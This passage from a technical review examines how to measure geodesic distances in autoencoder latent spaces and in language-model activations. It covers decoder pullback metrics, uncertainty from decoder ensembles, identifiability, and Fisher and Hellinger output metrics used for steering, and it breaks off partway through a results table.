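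This relabelling changes the distribution of the codes, but others do not. For example, a Gaussian prior over two latent coordinates stays the same if we rotate each code about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. A rotation that leaves (1, 0) in place and turns (2, 0) by 180 degrees increases the distance between them from 1 to 3. A decoder that first undoes the rotation generates the same data, so both labellings fit the data equally well.

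*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder geodesic distances, angles and volumes are the same for any two models that differ only by such a relabelling. The proof requires smooth decoders that never map two codes to the same point or flatten a latent direction, and that cover exactly the same surface. A VAE's decoder may break the first of these conditions. Two decoders trained separately on a finite sample also will not normally cover the same surface, so their geodesic distances can differ.

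### A good fit can give a bad length

The method measures the decoder's surface, so the distances are right only if that surface matches the data manifold. A close match in position is not enough, because length depends on the decoder's derivatives. For example, one could estimate the circumference of the noisy test circle, which is truly 6.28, by sorting 10,000 points by their true angles, averaging them in equal groups, and joining neighbouring averages with straight lines.

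| Number of groups | Points per group | Typical noise left in each average | Length of the closed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.09 | 9.0 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.18 | 52 |

Averaging removes most of the noise, which a neighbourhood graph cannot do. But when the averages are close together, the remaining noise makes the path zigzag. A flexible decoder that follows small groups of points would make the same error. This would be hard to detect from reconstruction error, since the average squared error on new points differs by only about 0.1% between the curves with 10 and 50 groups.

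The number of latent coordinates also has to be right. If a single coordinate describes a flat square, the decoder's curve has to wind back and forth across the square, and neighbouring points on different passes end up far apart along it. With too many coordinates, the decoder may use the extra ones to fit noise, or the codes may occupy a thin sheet with empty latent space around it. Estimates of intrinsic dimension could guide the choice, but they are often unreliable.

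### Holes in the latent space

A standard VAE has a latent space without holes or edges, but data manifolds often have both. For example, a decoder with one latent coordinate has to cut a circle somewhere. If the codes in the example above run from 0 to π, then 0.05 and π − 0.05 decode to points 0.2 apart across the cut, but the latent path between them has a decoded length of 6.08.

With two latent coordinates, the codes can form a ring, and the error is in the opposite direction, making the geodesic too short. Suppose the decoder is f(z) = (z₁, z₂, 0, …, 0) and the codes lie on the circle of radius 1. This decoder reproduces a noiseless test circle exactly. No data lie in the middle of the ring, so training does not determine the decoder there, and this one interpolates. Its metric is Euclidean, so the geodesic between opposite points runs straight through the empty middle and has length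 2, while the true distance along the circle is 3.14. The distortion ratio of geodesic to chord is then 1 instead of 1.57, which makes the curved manifold look flat.

The training objective can make this worse. Van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* that a Gaussian VAE may arrange periodic data in a ring, but the KL term pushes the codes towards the centre. A large enough weight β on that term collapses the ring.

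Holes also make findings of low curvature harder to interpret. In VAEs trained on photographs of faces and house numbers, Shao and colleagues found surprisingly little curvature, so straight lines in latent space were close to geodesics. The images may lie on gently curved manifolds, or the decoders may have interpolated smoothly across gaps. Measuring the decoder's surface cannot distinguish these explanations. Shao and colleagues also caution that they tested only one type of model on two image collections.

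### Using variance as a wall

Arvanitidis and colleagues keep geodesics out of empty regions by making those regions expensive to cross. They use a decoder with random output,

x = f(z) + σ(z) ⊙ ε,

where σ(z) gives a standard deviation for each output coordinate, ε is standard Gaussian noise, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If ε stays fixed during a small step, the decoded point moves because both f and σ change. The terms that mix the two changes average to zero, since ε has mean zero. The squared terms remain, and the average metric is

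G = JᵀJ + JσᵀJσ,

where Jσ is the Jacobian of σ. Paths become longer wherever σ changes quickly. In the ring example, suppose σ is 0.02 higher at the centre than on the ring in all 4,096 coordinates. The vector σ then changes by 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 on the way in and again on the way out. A path through the centre has a length of at least 2√(1 + 1.28²) ≈ 3.25, so going round the ring is shorter.

For this to work, σ must grow away from the data, but an ordinary network gives arbitrary values there. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore model 1/σ² as a positively weighted sum of radial basis functions, bumps of the form exp(−λ‖z − c‖²), plus a small constant. They place the centres c by k-means, an algorithm that groups codes around a chosen number of averages. Far from every centre, the bumps vanish and the variance becomes large. The researcher chooses a setting that controls how quickly this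 happens, and therefore where the high-variance region begins. The extra term also lengthens paths wherever σ varies along the data, so the result is no longer pure arc length.

In their main test, they clustered handwritten digits in a two-dimensional latent space, using three sets of three digits. Replacing straight-line distance with the new distance raised the F-measure, a score of agreement with the true labels, from 78% to 94%, from 78% to 90%, and from 65% to 81%. This is good evidence that the new distance separates the digits better, but weak evidence that it is accurate, because greatly exaggerating the gaps between digits would also help clustering.

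According to *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, such methods work poorly beyond a few latent dimensions. One likely reason is that distance to a centre stops indicating whether data are nearby. With 50 latent dimensions, codes that follow the prior lie about 7 units from the origin, but a centre that averages a large group of them lies much closer to it. The origin is therefore nearer to the centres than the codes are, and the method gives it a low variance even though there are almost no codes around it.

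### Distances between output distributions

The variance term assumes that the output noise is Gaussian. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, remove this restriction by treating the decoder's output as the parameters h(z) of a probability distribution. They measure a small step by the KL divergence between the distributions at its two ends. For a small change δ in the parameters, this is about ½δᵀIδ, where I is the Fisher information matrix, which measures the distribution's sensitivity to its parameters. The pullback metric becomes JₕᵀIJₕ, where Jₕ is the Jacobian of h. One can compute geodesics without calculating this metric, by minimising the sum of KL divergences along the path. The same program works for yes-or-no data, proportions or directions.

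For Gaussian outputs with a fixed standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the metric is JᵀJ/σ², so distances are in units of σ. Half the test circle then has length 3.14/0.02 = 157. A higher variance makes movements of the mean shorter under this metric. Geodesics avoid a high-variance region only because entering and leaving it adds length.

The new metric therefore does not solve the problem of holes by itself. In four VAEs trained on images of the digit 1, geodesics followed the data well only when the researchers forced high uncertainty in empty regions, and forcing this uncertainty mattered more than the choice of metric. In a two-dimensional latent space with codes around a noisy circle, geodesics followed the circle for five kinds of output distribution, although some paths failed to converge for yes-or-no outputs. *Pulling back information geometry* identifies the need for well-calibrated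 uncertainty as the method's largest practical obstacle.

### Regularising the decoder

Another approach is to train the autoencoder so that latent space is less distorted. Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023), in *Geometric Autoencoders*, illustrate the distortion by training an ordinary autoencoder with two latent coordinates on points from the Earth's land surface. On the resulting map, North and South America each looked larger than Eurasia and Africa combined, although the decoder restored all the continents to their proper sizes.

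A decoder with Jacobian J scales small latent areas by a factor of √det(JᵀJ). Nazari and colleagues penalize the variance of log det(JᵀJ) over the codes in each training batch, which encourages this factor to be the same everywhere. This makes areas on the map comparable, but not distances. A decoder that doubles lengths in one latent direction and halves them in the other preserves every area, yet equal latent distances can differ by a factor of four after decoding.

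The penalty also doesn't detect holes, because it applies only at the codes. A better map doesn't improve the geodesic distance either, because that distance depends on the decoder's surface and not on how its points are labelled. Nazari and colleagues designed the method for visualisation, and it had the best average rank among seven methods on measures such as how well the map preserved neighbourhoods.

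### Keeping the path on the codes

Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, deal with holes by keeping paths close to the manifold that the codes form. They add noise to the codes and train a second network, Π, to recover the original codes. Given a point near the codes, Π returns approximately the nearest point on the manifold, so the manifold is approximately the set of points where z = Π(z). The algorithm minimises the discretised energy while requiring every point of the path to satisfy this equation within a tolerance.

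On the ring, this forces the path to go around the hole, and its decoded length approaches 3.14. The method does not need a variance model and works with ordinary autoencoders. Hartwig and colleagues start the search from a path that stays at one endpoint and then jumps to the other, because a straight line could start the search in the hole.

The result depends on how much noise Π is trained with. Too little makes Π unreliable away from the codes, and too much makes it smooth away real structure. Tight clusters of codes cause the same problem here as in a neighbourhood graph. If Π is trained with little noise, there is no continuous path between the clusters. More noise can connect them, but the connection then results from the noise level the researcher chose.

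If the shape is known, one can build it into the latent space. Van Hulst and colleagues do this for products of circles, intervals and lines, and for shapes made by identifying points of such products, such as the Möbius strip. A circular latent coordinate has no cut and no empty middle. For activations, however, the shape is often what researchers are trying to discover.

### Tests against known distances

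Most tests of these methods show plausible images or better clusters, and few can show whether a distance is correct.

| Test | Latent dimension | Known true distances |
|---|---|---|
| Arvanitidis and colleagues, digits | 2 | no |
| *Pulling back information geometry*, circle | 2 | shape known, paths judged from plots |
| *Pulling back information geometry*, digits, walking and film choices | 2 | no |
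| Nazari and colleagues, the Earth | 2 | yes, but used only as an illustration |
| Nazari and colleagues, digits, clothing and cells | 2 | no |
| Van Hulst and colleagues, cylinder, torus and Möbius strip | 2 | yes |
| Hartwig and colleagues, torus | 3 | yes |
| Hartwig and colleagues, body shapes | 24 | for nearby pairs, used in training |
| Hartwig and colleagues, recorded movement | 10 | no |
| Hartwig and colleagues, rotating toy cow | 16 | yes, used in training |
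| Hartwig and colleagues, human poses | 84 | no |

Chen and colleagues also tested decoder geodesics on synthetic data with a known answer. Hartwig and colleagues tested their algorithm on a torus. Given the exact torus, their algorithm and an established one found paths with almost identical energies (4.7889 and 4.7892), and paths based on a learned constraint Π stayed close to the true geodesic. The torus itself served as the latent manifold, so no decoder had to learn it from data. The test therefore supports the path search and the learned constraint, but it doesn't measure the errors of a fitted decoder.

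The body shapes are closer to activations in size, with 3,750 output coordinates and 24 latent ones. However, they are clean computer-generated meshes, and Hartwig and colleagues judged the paths mainly by whether the bodies passed through themselves, a test that a path of the wrong length can still pass.

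## Decoder ensembles and uncertainty about distance

A single decoder gives one length for each path, even if the path crosses a region without data. Several decoders trained on the same data tend to differ most in such regions, because no data constrain the surface there. Existing methods use these differences to keep geodesics close to the data. Researchers have hardly tested whether the differences also indicate how wrong a distance might be.

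### The case for model uncertainty

Hauberg (2018) argues in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* that a single smooth decoder cannot recover the geometry of a manifold with a hole, even from unlimited noise-free data. The data determine the decoder and its derivatives on the manifold, so the metric is correct there. Elsewhere the metric depends on how the decoder extrapolates.

Hauberg analyzes two kernel methods, which predict each output from a weighted combination of training points. With a Gaussian kernel, the decoder becomes constant far from the data. Its derivatives vanish, so movement there adds no length, and Hauberg calls these regions teleports. Adding a linear term makes the surface flat far from the data, and geodesics become almost straight. Neural networks have the same problem, because the usual preference for smooth functions keeps derivatives small where there are no data.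 Hauberg therefore attributes the nearly straight geodesics that Shao and colleagues found in image models to ignoring uncertainty, and thinks we can learn little about the images from them.

The proposed remedy is a probability distribution over decoders. The Jacobian J is then random, and the expected metric is

E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + cov(J),

where cov(J) adds up, over all output coordinates, the covariance matrices of that coordinate's derivatives. For example, suppose two equally likely decoders turn the same small latent step into movements proportional to (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The average movement is (1, 0), with squared length 1. Each decoder's own movement has squared length 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is the variance. Differences between decoders therefore lengthen paths.

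Hauberg's decoders are Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, and their variance has an exact formula. The Jacobian covariance, cov(J), goes to zero near dense data and approaches a constant far away. If that constant is large enough, geodesics stay near the data.

For a ring of radius 1 with an empty middle, the decoders have to differ considerably to make crossing the middle longer than going round the ring. Suppose the average decoder is flat across the middle, and each decoder displaces the centre by a typical distance h in its own direction. A straight crossing then has an expected-metric length of at least 2√(1 + h²). It is guaranteed to be longer than the route round the ring, which has length 3.14, only if h is above 1.21, and a path that cuts off only part of the ring can be shorter than a straight crossing. Decoders that all interpolate smoothly may well differ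 by less than that.

The expected metric also lengthens paths along the data wherever the decoders differ. This extra length is an error, although it is useful in empty regions.

Minimising expected energy can select a different path from minimising expected length. At constant speed, a path with length 1 under every decoder has an expected energy of 1. A path with length 0.5 under one decoder and 1.4 under an equally likely second one has a shorter expected length, 0.95, but a higher expected energy, 1.105. Hauberg shows that the difference is the variance of the speed along the path, so minimising expected energy favours paths whose length varies little between decoders. With many independent output coordinates, this variance becomes small relative to the length.

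Hauberg tested the argument on 200 noisy points from a bent circle in 1,000 dimensions, with the latent codes already arranged in a ring. Geodesics from an ordinary autoencoder were almost straight, yet their lengths correlated at 0.975 with those of the true arcs. Geodesics from the Gaussian process followed the ring, and their lengths correlated at 0.997. Correlation is a weak test here, because the chord and arc lengths between random pairs of points on a plain circle already correlate at 0.98. The position of the paths is more informative, and the autoencoder's were on average more than three times as far from the true arcs as those of the Gaussian process.

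### Noise in the data

Uncertainty about the decoder differs from noise in the data. Collecting more points on the test circle reduces uncertainty about the circle's position but doesn't shorten the noise vectors. Uncertainty about the decoder is greatest in the middle of the ring, where there is no noise to measure.

A variational autoencoder with a learned standard deviation σ(z) models the noise. When Hauberg used an ordinary network for σ, the geodesics on the bent circle were again almost straight. The network interpolates σ smoothly, which Hauberg compares to measuring the temperature precisely at both poles and concluding that one knows it just as precisely at the equator.

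The radial-basis variance model avoids this by using a noise parameter as a proxy for uncertainty about the decoder. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) still uses this design in its pullback metrics, but notes that the one that measures changes in the output distribution needs a correctly calibrated variance.

The resulting distance is also hard to interpret. Hauberg points out that noise drawn independently at each point does not give a smooth random surface. The metric JᵀJ + JσᵀJσ is more sensibly read as measuring length on a surface in a space with twice as many dimensions as the data, where the standard deviations are the extra coordinates. Two codes with the same decoded mean can then be far apart because their standard deviations differ.

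### One encoder and several decoders

In 2024, Syrota and colleagues proposed representing uncertainty about the decoder with an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting weights. They use several decoders but only one encoder, because the encoder is a tool for fitting the model and not part of it. For each batch of data, they update one randomly chosen decoder.

The shared encoder gives all the decoders the same latent coordinates, so their outputs can be compared at the same code. Separately trained networks have no common coordinates, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) examines how much of the uncertainty in an ensemble's latent space comes from each network's arbitrary coordinates. Describing points by their proximity to other points, rather than by their coordinates, removed much of the disagreement.

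Syrota and colleagues first checked that their decoders differed in the right places. In a two-dimensional latent space for three classes of handwritten digits, the standard deviation between decoders generally grew with distance from the codes. They then minimised the expected energy, which for a path through the codes z₀, …, z_K is proportional to

Σ E‖f_θ(z_k) − f_θ(z_{k−1})‖².

Here θ is a random member of the ensemble, and the same member decodes both ends of a step. The resulting paths did not follow the data as closely as the researchers had hoped. They suspect that the ensemble underestimates uncertainty because all its members train on the same data points. Another possible cause, suggested by the ring, is that even realistic differences between decoders are too small to make a shortcut longer than the detour.

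### Mixing decoders along a path

To give uncertainty more weight, Syrota and colleagues changed the energy. Let x₁ and x₂ be the decoded ends of a step, V₁ and V₂ their total variances across the ensemble, and C their total covariance. The expected squared length of the step is

E‖x₂ − x₁‖² = ‖E[x₂] − E[x₁]‖² + V₁ + V₂ − 2C.

They drop the last term. In practice, this means drawing a decoder independently for each end of the step, so the two ends are usually decoded by different members of the ensemble.

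They justify this by arguing that in a Gaussian process the covariance tends to zero as two codes move apart, and that ensembles tend to perform better when their members' predictions are less correlated. But the covariance is essential for short steps. As z₂ approaches z₁, V₂ and C both approach V₁, and the three terms cancel. Without C, a step from a point to itself has an expected squared length of 2V₁ instead of zero.

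The result therefore depends on the number of steps. Suppose the average decoded path has length 1, and the total variance is 0.01 at every point. With K equal steps, each step contributes 1/K² for the movement and 0.02 for the uncertainty, so the sum is

1/K + 0.02K.

The last column of the table gives the path length that one would get by adding up the root-mean-square lengths of the mixed steps.

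| Steps | Length term | Uncertainty term | Apparent path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 14.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 141 |

The uncertainty term is twice the length term at 10 steps and 200 times the length term at 100 steps. Noise lengthened the graph paths on the test circle in the same way.

Dividing a path into more steps normally gives a better approximation to a geodesic. The convergence theorem that Hartwig and colleagues rely on requires the cost of a step to match the squared distance to within an error on the order of the distance cubed. The modified cost fails this condition because it stays positive when the distance is zero.

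With many steps, the search mostly minimises the variance at the points it visits. It can improve the score by placing most points where the decoders agree and crossing the remaining gaps in a few long steps, although Syrota and colleagues limit this by using smooth splines. The method may still work well for keeping paths near the data. But the number of steps acts as a weight on uncertainty, so a study needs to report it. The 2024 paper gives neither this number nor the size of the ensemble. The 2025 paper by Syrota and colleagues multiplies the sum in the energy by 1/(2Δt), where Δt is the step size, but this scales both terms equally and doesn't change the balance between them.

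Measuring the finished path with one decoder at a time avoids part of the problem. The length then converges as the steps get shorter, but the choice of path still depends on the number of steps in the search. *Curveball Steering* avoids this dependence entirely by averaging its decoders' JᵀJ matrices. It also adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to the metric, which makes distances depend slightly on the arbitrary latent coordinates.

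### Stability under retraining

Syrota and colleagues tested whether their distances stayed the same when they retrained the model. They compared the ensemble with the radial-basis method, using ten radial-basis components, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). For each method, they trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the geodesic distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model, which gave 30 distances for each pair. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean, so a lower value means a more stable distance.

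They then compared the two coefficients for each pair with a paired t-test. A negative t-statistic means that the ensemble's distances varied less.

| Data | Latent dimensions | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | 2 | −16.8 |
| MNIST, all digits | 2 | −16.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | −15.3 |
| MNIST, all digits | 50 | −6.5 |

The test's null hypothesis is that the ensemble has the lower coefficient of variation, which is what the researchers want to show. Normally the null hypothesis is the opposite of the researchers' claim, so a small p-value counts in their favour. Here the p-values are 0.999 or higher, which means only that the data do not contradict the claim. The t-statistics do support it, because a test in the usual direction would have decisively rejected the opposite hypothesis.

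The t-statistics measure how consistent the advantage is across pairs, not how large it is. With 100 pairs, a value of −16.8 means the average difference is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the differences, and −6.5 means about 0.65 times. The test treats the pairs as independent, although all 100 distances come from the same 30 models. If one model stretches its whole latent surface, many distances change together, so the t-statistics overstate the evidence.

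A coefficient of variation can also fall without the distances becoming more reliable. If a distance has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across models, the coefficient is 10%, and adding 1 to every distance halves it to 5%. If the reported distances include an uncertainty term that is similar in every model, that term would have the same effect.

Stable distances can be wrong. If every decoder interpolates linearly across the ring, every retraining gives a distance of 2 between opposite points instead of 3.14, and the coefficient of variation is zero. High dimensions make this problem worse, because independent errors in thousands of coordinates add up to nearly the same total each time. The closed path through 50 group averages of the test circle had a length of 9.0, which is 43% too long. Repeating the calculation with 10,000 new points would change that length by only about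 0.1%.

The result in 50 dimensions may illustrate the same problem. Syrota and colleagues say that the radial-basis method breaks down beyond a few latent dimensions, but the ensemble's advantage in stability was least consistent in 50 dimensions. This may be because the radial-basis distances are stable but inaccurate.

### Identifiable distances

A quantity is identifiable if every version of a model that fits the data distribution equally well gives it the same value. Syrota and colleagues proved in 2025 that decoder geodesic distances are identifiable under the conditions of their relabelling theorem. They also proved that straight-line latent distances can be identifiable only if the decoder's surface is intrinsically flat, so these distances are not identifiable in a model of an intrinsically curved manifold.

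They tested the practical benefit with ensembles of eight decoders, again using 30 trained models and 100 pairs of points, but this time compared geodesic distances with straight-line latent distances. On three classes of MNIST, with a decoder that satisfies the theorem's conditions, the t-statistic was −8.6. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, they used 64 latent dimensions and a decoder that may map two codes to the same image, and the t-statistic was −22.3. The null hypothesis again favoured the geodesic distances. In their CelebA example, the images along the geodesic looked much like those along the straight line, although the distances differed significantly in stability.

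The experiment does not test the theorem directly, because retrained decoders cover somewhat different surfaces. The experiment also uses the energy that mixes decoders. This energy depends only on decoded points, so relabelling the latent space for all decoders at once does not change it. But its minimum depends on the number of steps, so the minimum is not a length, even though it is identifiable.

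The theorem also assumes that a metric on the data space has already been chosen. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that this choice directly affects the distances. They argue that most data come with units of measurement that make the choice easier, but activation coordinates have no such units.

For some purposes, it may be unnecessary to search for a geodesic. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) compares the decoded energy of straight latent lines with that of optimised geodesics, using 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With only eight points along each path, the rank correlation between the two energies was above 0.99. The models were single autoencoders without an uncertainty term, so Hauberg's argument predicts nearly straight geodesics whatever the shape of the data. The result supports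 using straight lines to rank distances within such a model, but it does not show that either set of distances is correct.

### Calibration against known distances

An ensemble is calibrated if the spread of its distance estimates matches their errors. Testing this for activations requires data with known geodesic distances and with the dimension, sample size and noise of a real layer. Artificial data should include shapes that cause different errors, such as a ring with an empty middle, a sharply bent curve, a sphere, and clusters separated by gaps. One could also add a curve of known length to activations recorded from a language model, so that the model's own variation replaces Gaussian noise.

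Suppose each of the eight decoders in an ensemble is used to compute a separate geodesic length. If the true length behaved like a ninth draw from the same distribution, it would fall between the smallest and largest of the eight with probability 7/9, or 78%. One can test this by checking whether it does so about that often across independent datasets. With 100 datasets, the standard error of the observed rate would be about four percentage points. Measuring 100 pairs in one dataset would not be enough, because the pairs share the same errors. Changing only the random seeds would miss any error that comes from the sample.

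The comparison should use the lengths themselves, not correlations. It should cover several step counts and report pairs on opposite sides of a hole separately from close pairs. On the ring, the range of lengths from eight decoders that interpolate smoothly might never include the true length. An uncertainty penalty might move the paths back onto the ring, but the test would still have to measure whether the penalty had made them too long.

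## Distance defined by the network's outputs

The methods described so far all start from Euclidean distance between activations, even when they add it up along a graph or a decoded surface. But Euclidean steps of equal length can affect the network's output by different amounts. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (a, b), and the next layer uses only b. Moving from (0, 0) to (10, 0) has no effect on the output, while moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1), a tenth of the distance, may change the prediction completely.

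An output metric measures the length of a step in activation space by how much the step changes the network's output distribution. The mathematics is the same as for the decoder pullback metric, which measures movement along a surface fitted to data, but here the function maps activations to the network's predictions.

### Euclidean distance as a choice

Two networks can make identical predictions and still have different distances between their activations. A language model computes each token's score, or logit, as the inner product of its final activation and that token's output vector, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the transposed inverse of A. This preserves the inner products, and therefore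 the predictions, but changes the Euclidean distances. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, extends the argument to inner layers, where the next computation can undo any invertible linear change.

How much activations can change without affecting a network's function depends on where in the network one measures them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that attention compares vectors called queries and keys, and that opposite changes to the two cancel out. The lengths of queries and the angles between them can therefore change without affecting the model's function. The same change has no effect on the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output and from which most activation studies take their points. Euclidean distance may be meaningful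 there, but it still needs a justification.

### Hellinger distance and the Fisher metric

The Hellinger distance between two distributions p and q is

d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) · ‖√p − √q‖,

where √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Probabilities sum to 1, so √p is a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the Hellinger distance is a chord of that sphere divided by √2. The arc between the same two points has length arccos Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which Arvanitidis and colleagues use as the geodesic distance between distributions over discrete outcomes.

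The Fisher metric gives the length of a small step. If the logits change by a small vector δ, the squared length is

δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ,

which is the variance of δ's entries when one draws an outcome from p. Adding the same amount to every logit has length zero, because it does not change the probabilities. As with decoders, half the squared length approximates the KL divergence. For small steps, the Fisher length is 2√2 times the Hellinger distance, so both give the same shortest paths.

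Picozzi favours the Fisher metric because Chentsov proved that it is, up to scale, the only metric on distributions that stays the same under transformations that preserve statistical information. For example, if a fair coin flip assigns one of two labels to each "yes" outcome, the labels add no information. Fisher lengths therefore stay the same, but Euclidean distances between the lists of probabilities shrink.

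To pull the metric back to an activation h, let J(h) be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to h. Then

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J(h).

### A choice between two outcomes

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise. The log-odds are u = log(p/(1 − p)), and we can take the two logits to be u and 0. A small step du changes the logits by (du, 0). The variance of a quantity that equals du with probability p and 0 otherwise is

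p(1 − p) du².

Equal steps in the log-odds therefore count for less as the model becomes more certain.

| Probability of "yes" | Log-odds | p(1 − p) | Length of a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.030 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.0010 | 0.003 |

The log-odds range from minus infinity to infinity, but the whole range has a length of only π. If the activation is (a, b) and the log-odds are 3b, a step (da, db) has squared length 9p(1 − p) db², whatever da is.

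### Steps of finite size

The formula holds for small steps. Picozzi compared the predicted KL divergence with the measured one for 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The median ratio was 1.000 and the range was 0.95 to 1.22. Calculus guarantees agreement for small enough steps, so this mainly confirms that the calculation was done correctly. A more demanding test switched off single sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-410M. Over 303 such interventions, the predicted change had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured change, though the feature's activation strength alone gave 0.896.

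Replacing a word is a larger step, and the metric at one point can be poor at predicting how much such a step changes the output. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) took 200 messages to a bank's chatbot and made 50 variants of each by replacing one token. They ranked pairs of variants by several distances between the input embeddings and compared these rankings with the change in the next-token distribution. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average rank correlation was 0.21 for Euclidean distance and 0.40 for the Fisher length evaluated at one prompt. It rose to 0.84 when they added up Fisher lengths along the straight line between the two prompts. For changes from the original message to a variant, the metric at the original message did about as well as Euclidean distance (0.218 against 0.214).

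Euclidean distance was at a disadvantage here because single-token replacements all lie at similar distances. Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge that the integrated length is of little use for prediction, because it needs several evaluations along the path, while running the model on both prompts gives the answer directly. They also found that in GPT-2 the metric rose to about four times its endpoint value near the middle of the path, where embeddings do not correspond to any token. The straight line may therefore be much longer under this metric than the shortest path.

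### Directions with zero length

A proper metric gives every step a positive length, but G may not. Its rank is at most the number of outcomes minus one, as Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometric Wall*. If the outcomes are the seven weekdays and "other", G has rank at most seven, so at least 4,089 independent directions in a 4,096-dimensional layer have zero length. Such a metric is called degenerate. Different activations can be at distance zero from each other, and a path can go arbitrarily far along the zero-length directions, even far away from natural activations, without adding to its length.

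With the full vocabulary as outcomes, the bound no longer forces this, but most directions still have very little effect. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small and found that it differed from the nearest multiple of the Euclidean metric by more than 97%, which is equivalent to a participation ratio below about 45 out of 768 dimensions. For two models with 8 billion parameters, they report an effective rank below 0.2% of 4,096, or about eight directions. Their approximation kept only 50 directions, so this figure could not have exceeded 1.2%.

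The unevenness affects steering. Wang and colleagues looked for the step that changes a verb's form while disturbing other predictions the least. When they replaced G with the Euclidean metric and changed nothing else, the median disturbance was 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small. At early and middle layers, it was 1.8 times as large in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as large in Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layers they tested in these two larger models, the difference was no longer significant.

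The usual remedy for degeneracy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, εI, to G. Lengths in directions that do not change the outputs then depend only on the Euclidean metric, scaled by √ε. With ε = 0.001 and √p as the output coordinates, a step of Euclidean length 50 that leaves the outputs unchanged is about as long as the arc between two predictions that assign probability 1 to different classes.

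### Prompts, outcomes and cost

Later layers also use information from earlier tokens, so the same activation can have different effects in different prompts. The output distance between two activations therefore depends on the prompt. One can average G over several prompts, as Picozzi does to find steering updates that work on new prompts, but the result depends on the choice of prompts.

Distance depends just as much on which outcomes are counted separately. If all tokens except the weekdays count as "other", a step that changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog" has length zero. Merging outcomes can shorten distances but never lengthen them. A metric based on the next token also misses information that the model stores for use several tokens later.

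The metric takes a lot of computation. For a short prompt and a modern vocabulary, the Jacobian of the logits has more than a billion entries. Cavanagh and colleagues avoid building it by calculating only its product with the step of interest, which took about five GPU-hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues use about 1,000 likely tokens and keep the Jacobian fixed while they steer. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) works at the final layer, where the metric doesn't need a Jacobian, but must still update a covariance matrix at every step. It reports very small errors when the calculation keeps only the 20,000 most likely tokens.

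### The causal inner product

An earlier proposal uses one metric for the whole space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the inner product should reflect the structure of language. Their poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs* defines the causal inner product as one in which two concepts are perpendicular whenever they are causally separable, meaning that each can vary freely without the other. The language of a word and the gender it expresses are an example. In practice, they construct this inner product from the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary.

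At the final layer, the Fisher metric is the covariance of the output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The causal inner product weights every token equally, so for final activations it equals the Fisher metric at a point where all tokens are equally likely. It can be computed once, without a prompt, but it doesn't reflect that a step changes the output probabilities less when one token already has nearly all the probability. Because the causal inner product is the same at every point, straight lines remain the shortest paths.

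*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicular directions found with this approach appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. One likely reason is that the construction spreads the variance evenly over all directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so finding two concepts nearly perpendicular is weak evidence that they are separable.

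### Steering with a learned Hellinger metric

Wurgaft and colleagues defined an output metric for steering but did not compute its Jacobian. Instead, they found paths by adjusting activations until the outputs followed a chosen course. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) replace the computationally demanding metric with a learned approximation. They train an encoder φ on about 1,000 activations per task, from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, so that the Euclidean distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the model's output distributions over the task's answers plus "other". The metric is JᵀJ + εI, where J is now the Jacobian of φ. The path search works as it does for decoders, starting from a straight line with 50 segments.

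They compared these paths with straight lines and with labelled splines, the curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fit through averaged activations. Each of the four tasks asks for the weekday, month, letter or age that comes a given number of steps after another. The table's deviation score adds up the distances along the path between the model's output and a curve through its typical outputs, so lower is better. The last two columns give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

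| Task (answers) | Deviation, line | Deviation, spline | Deviation, learned | Target, line and spline | Target, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
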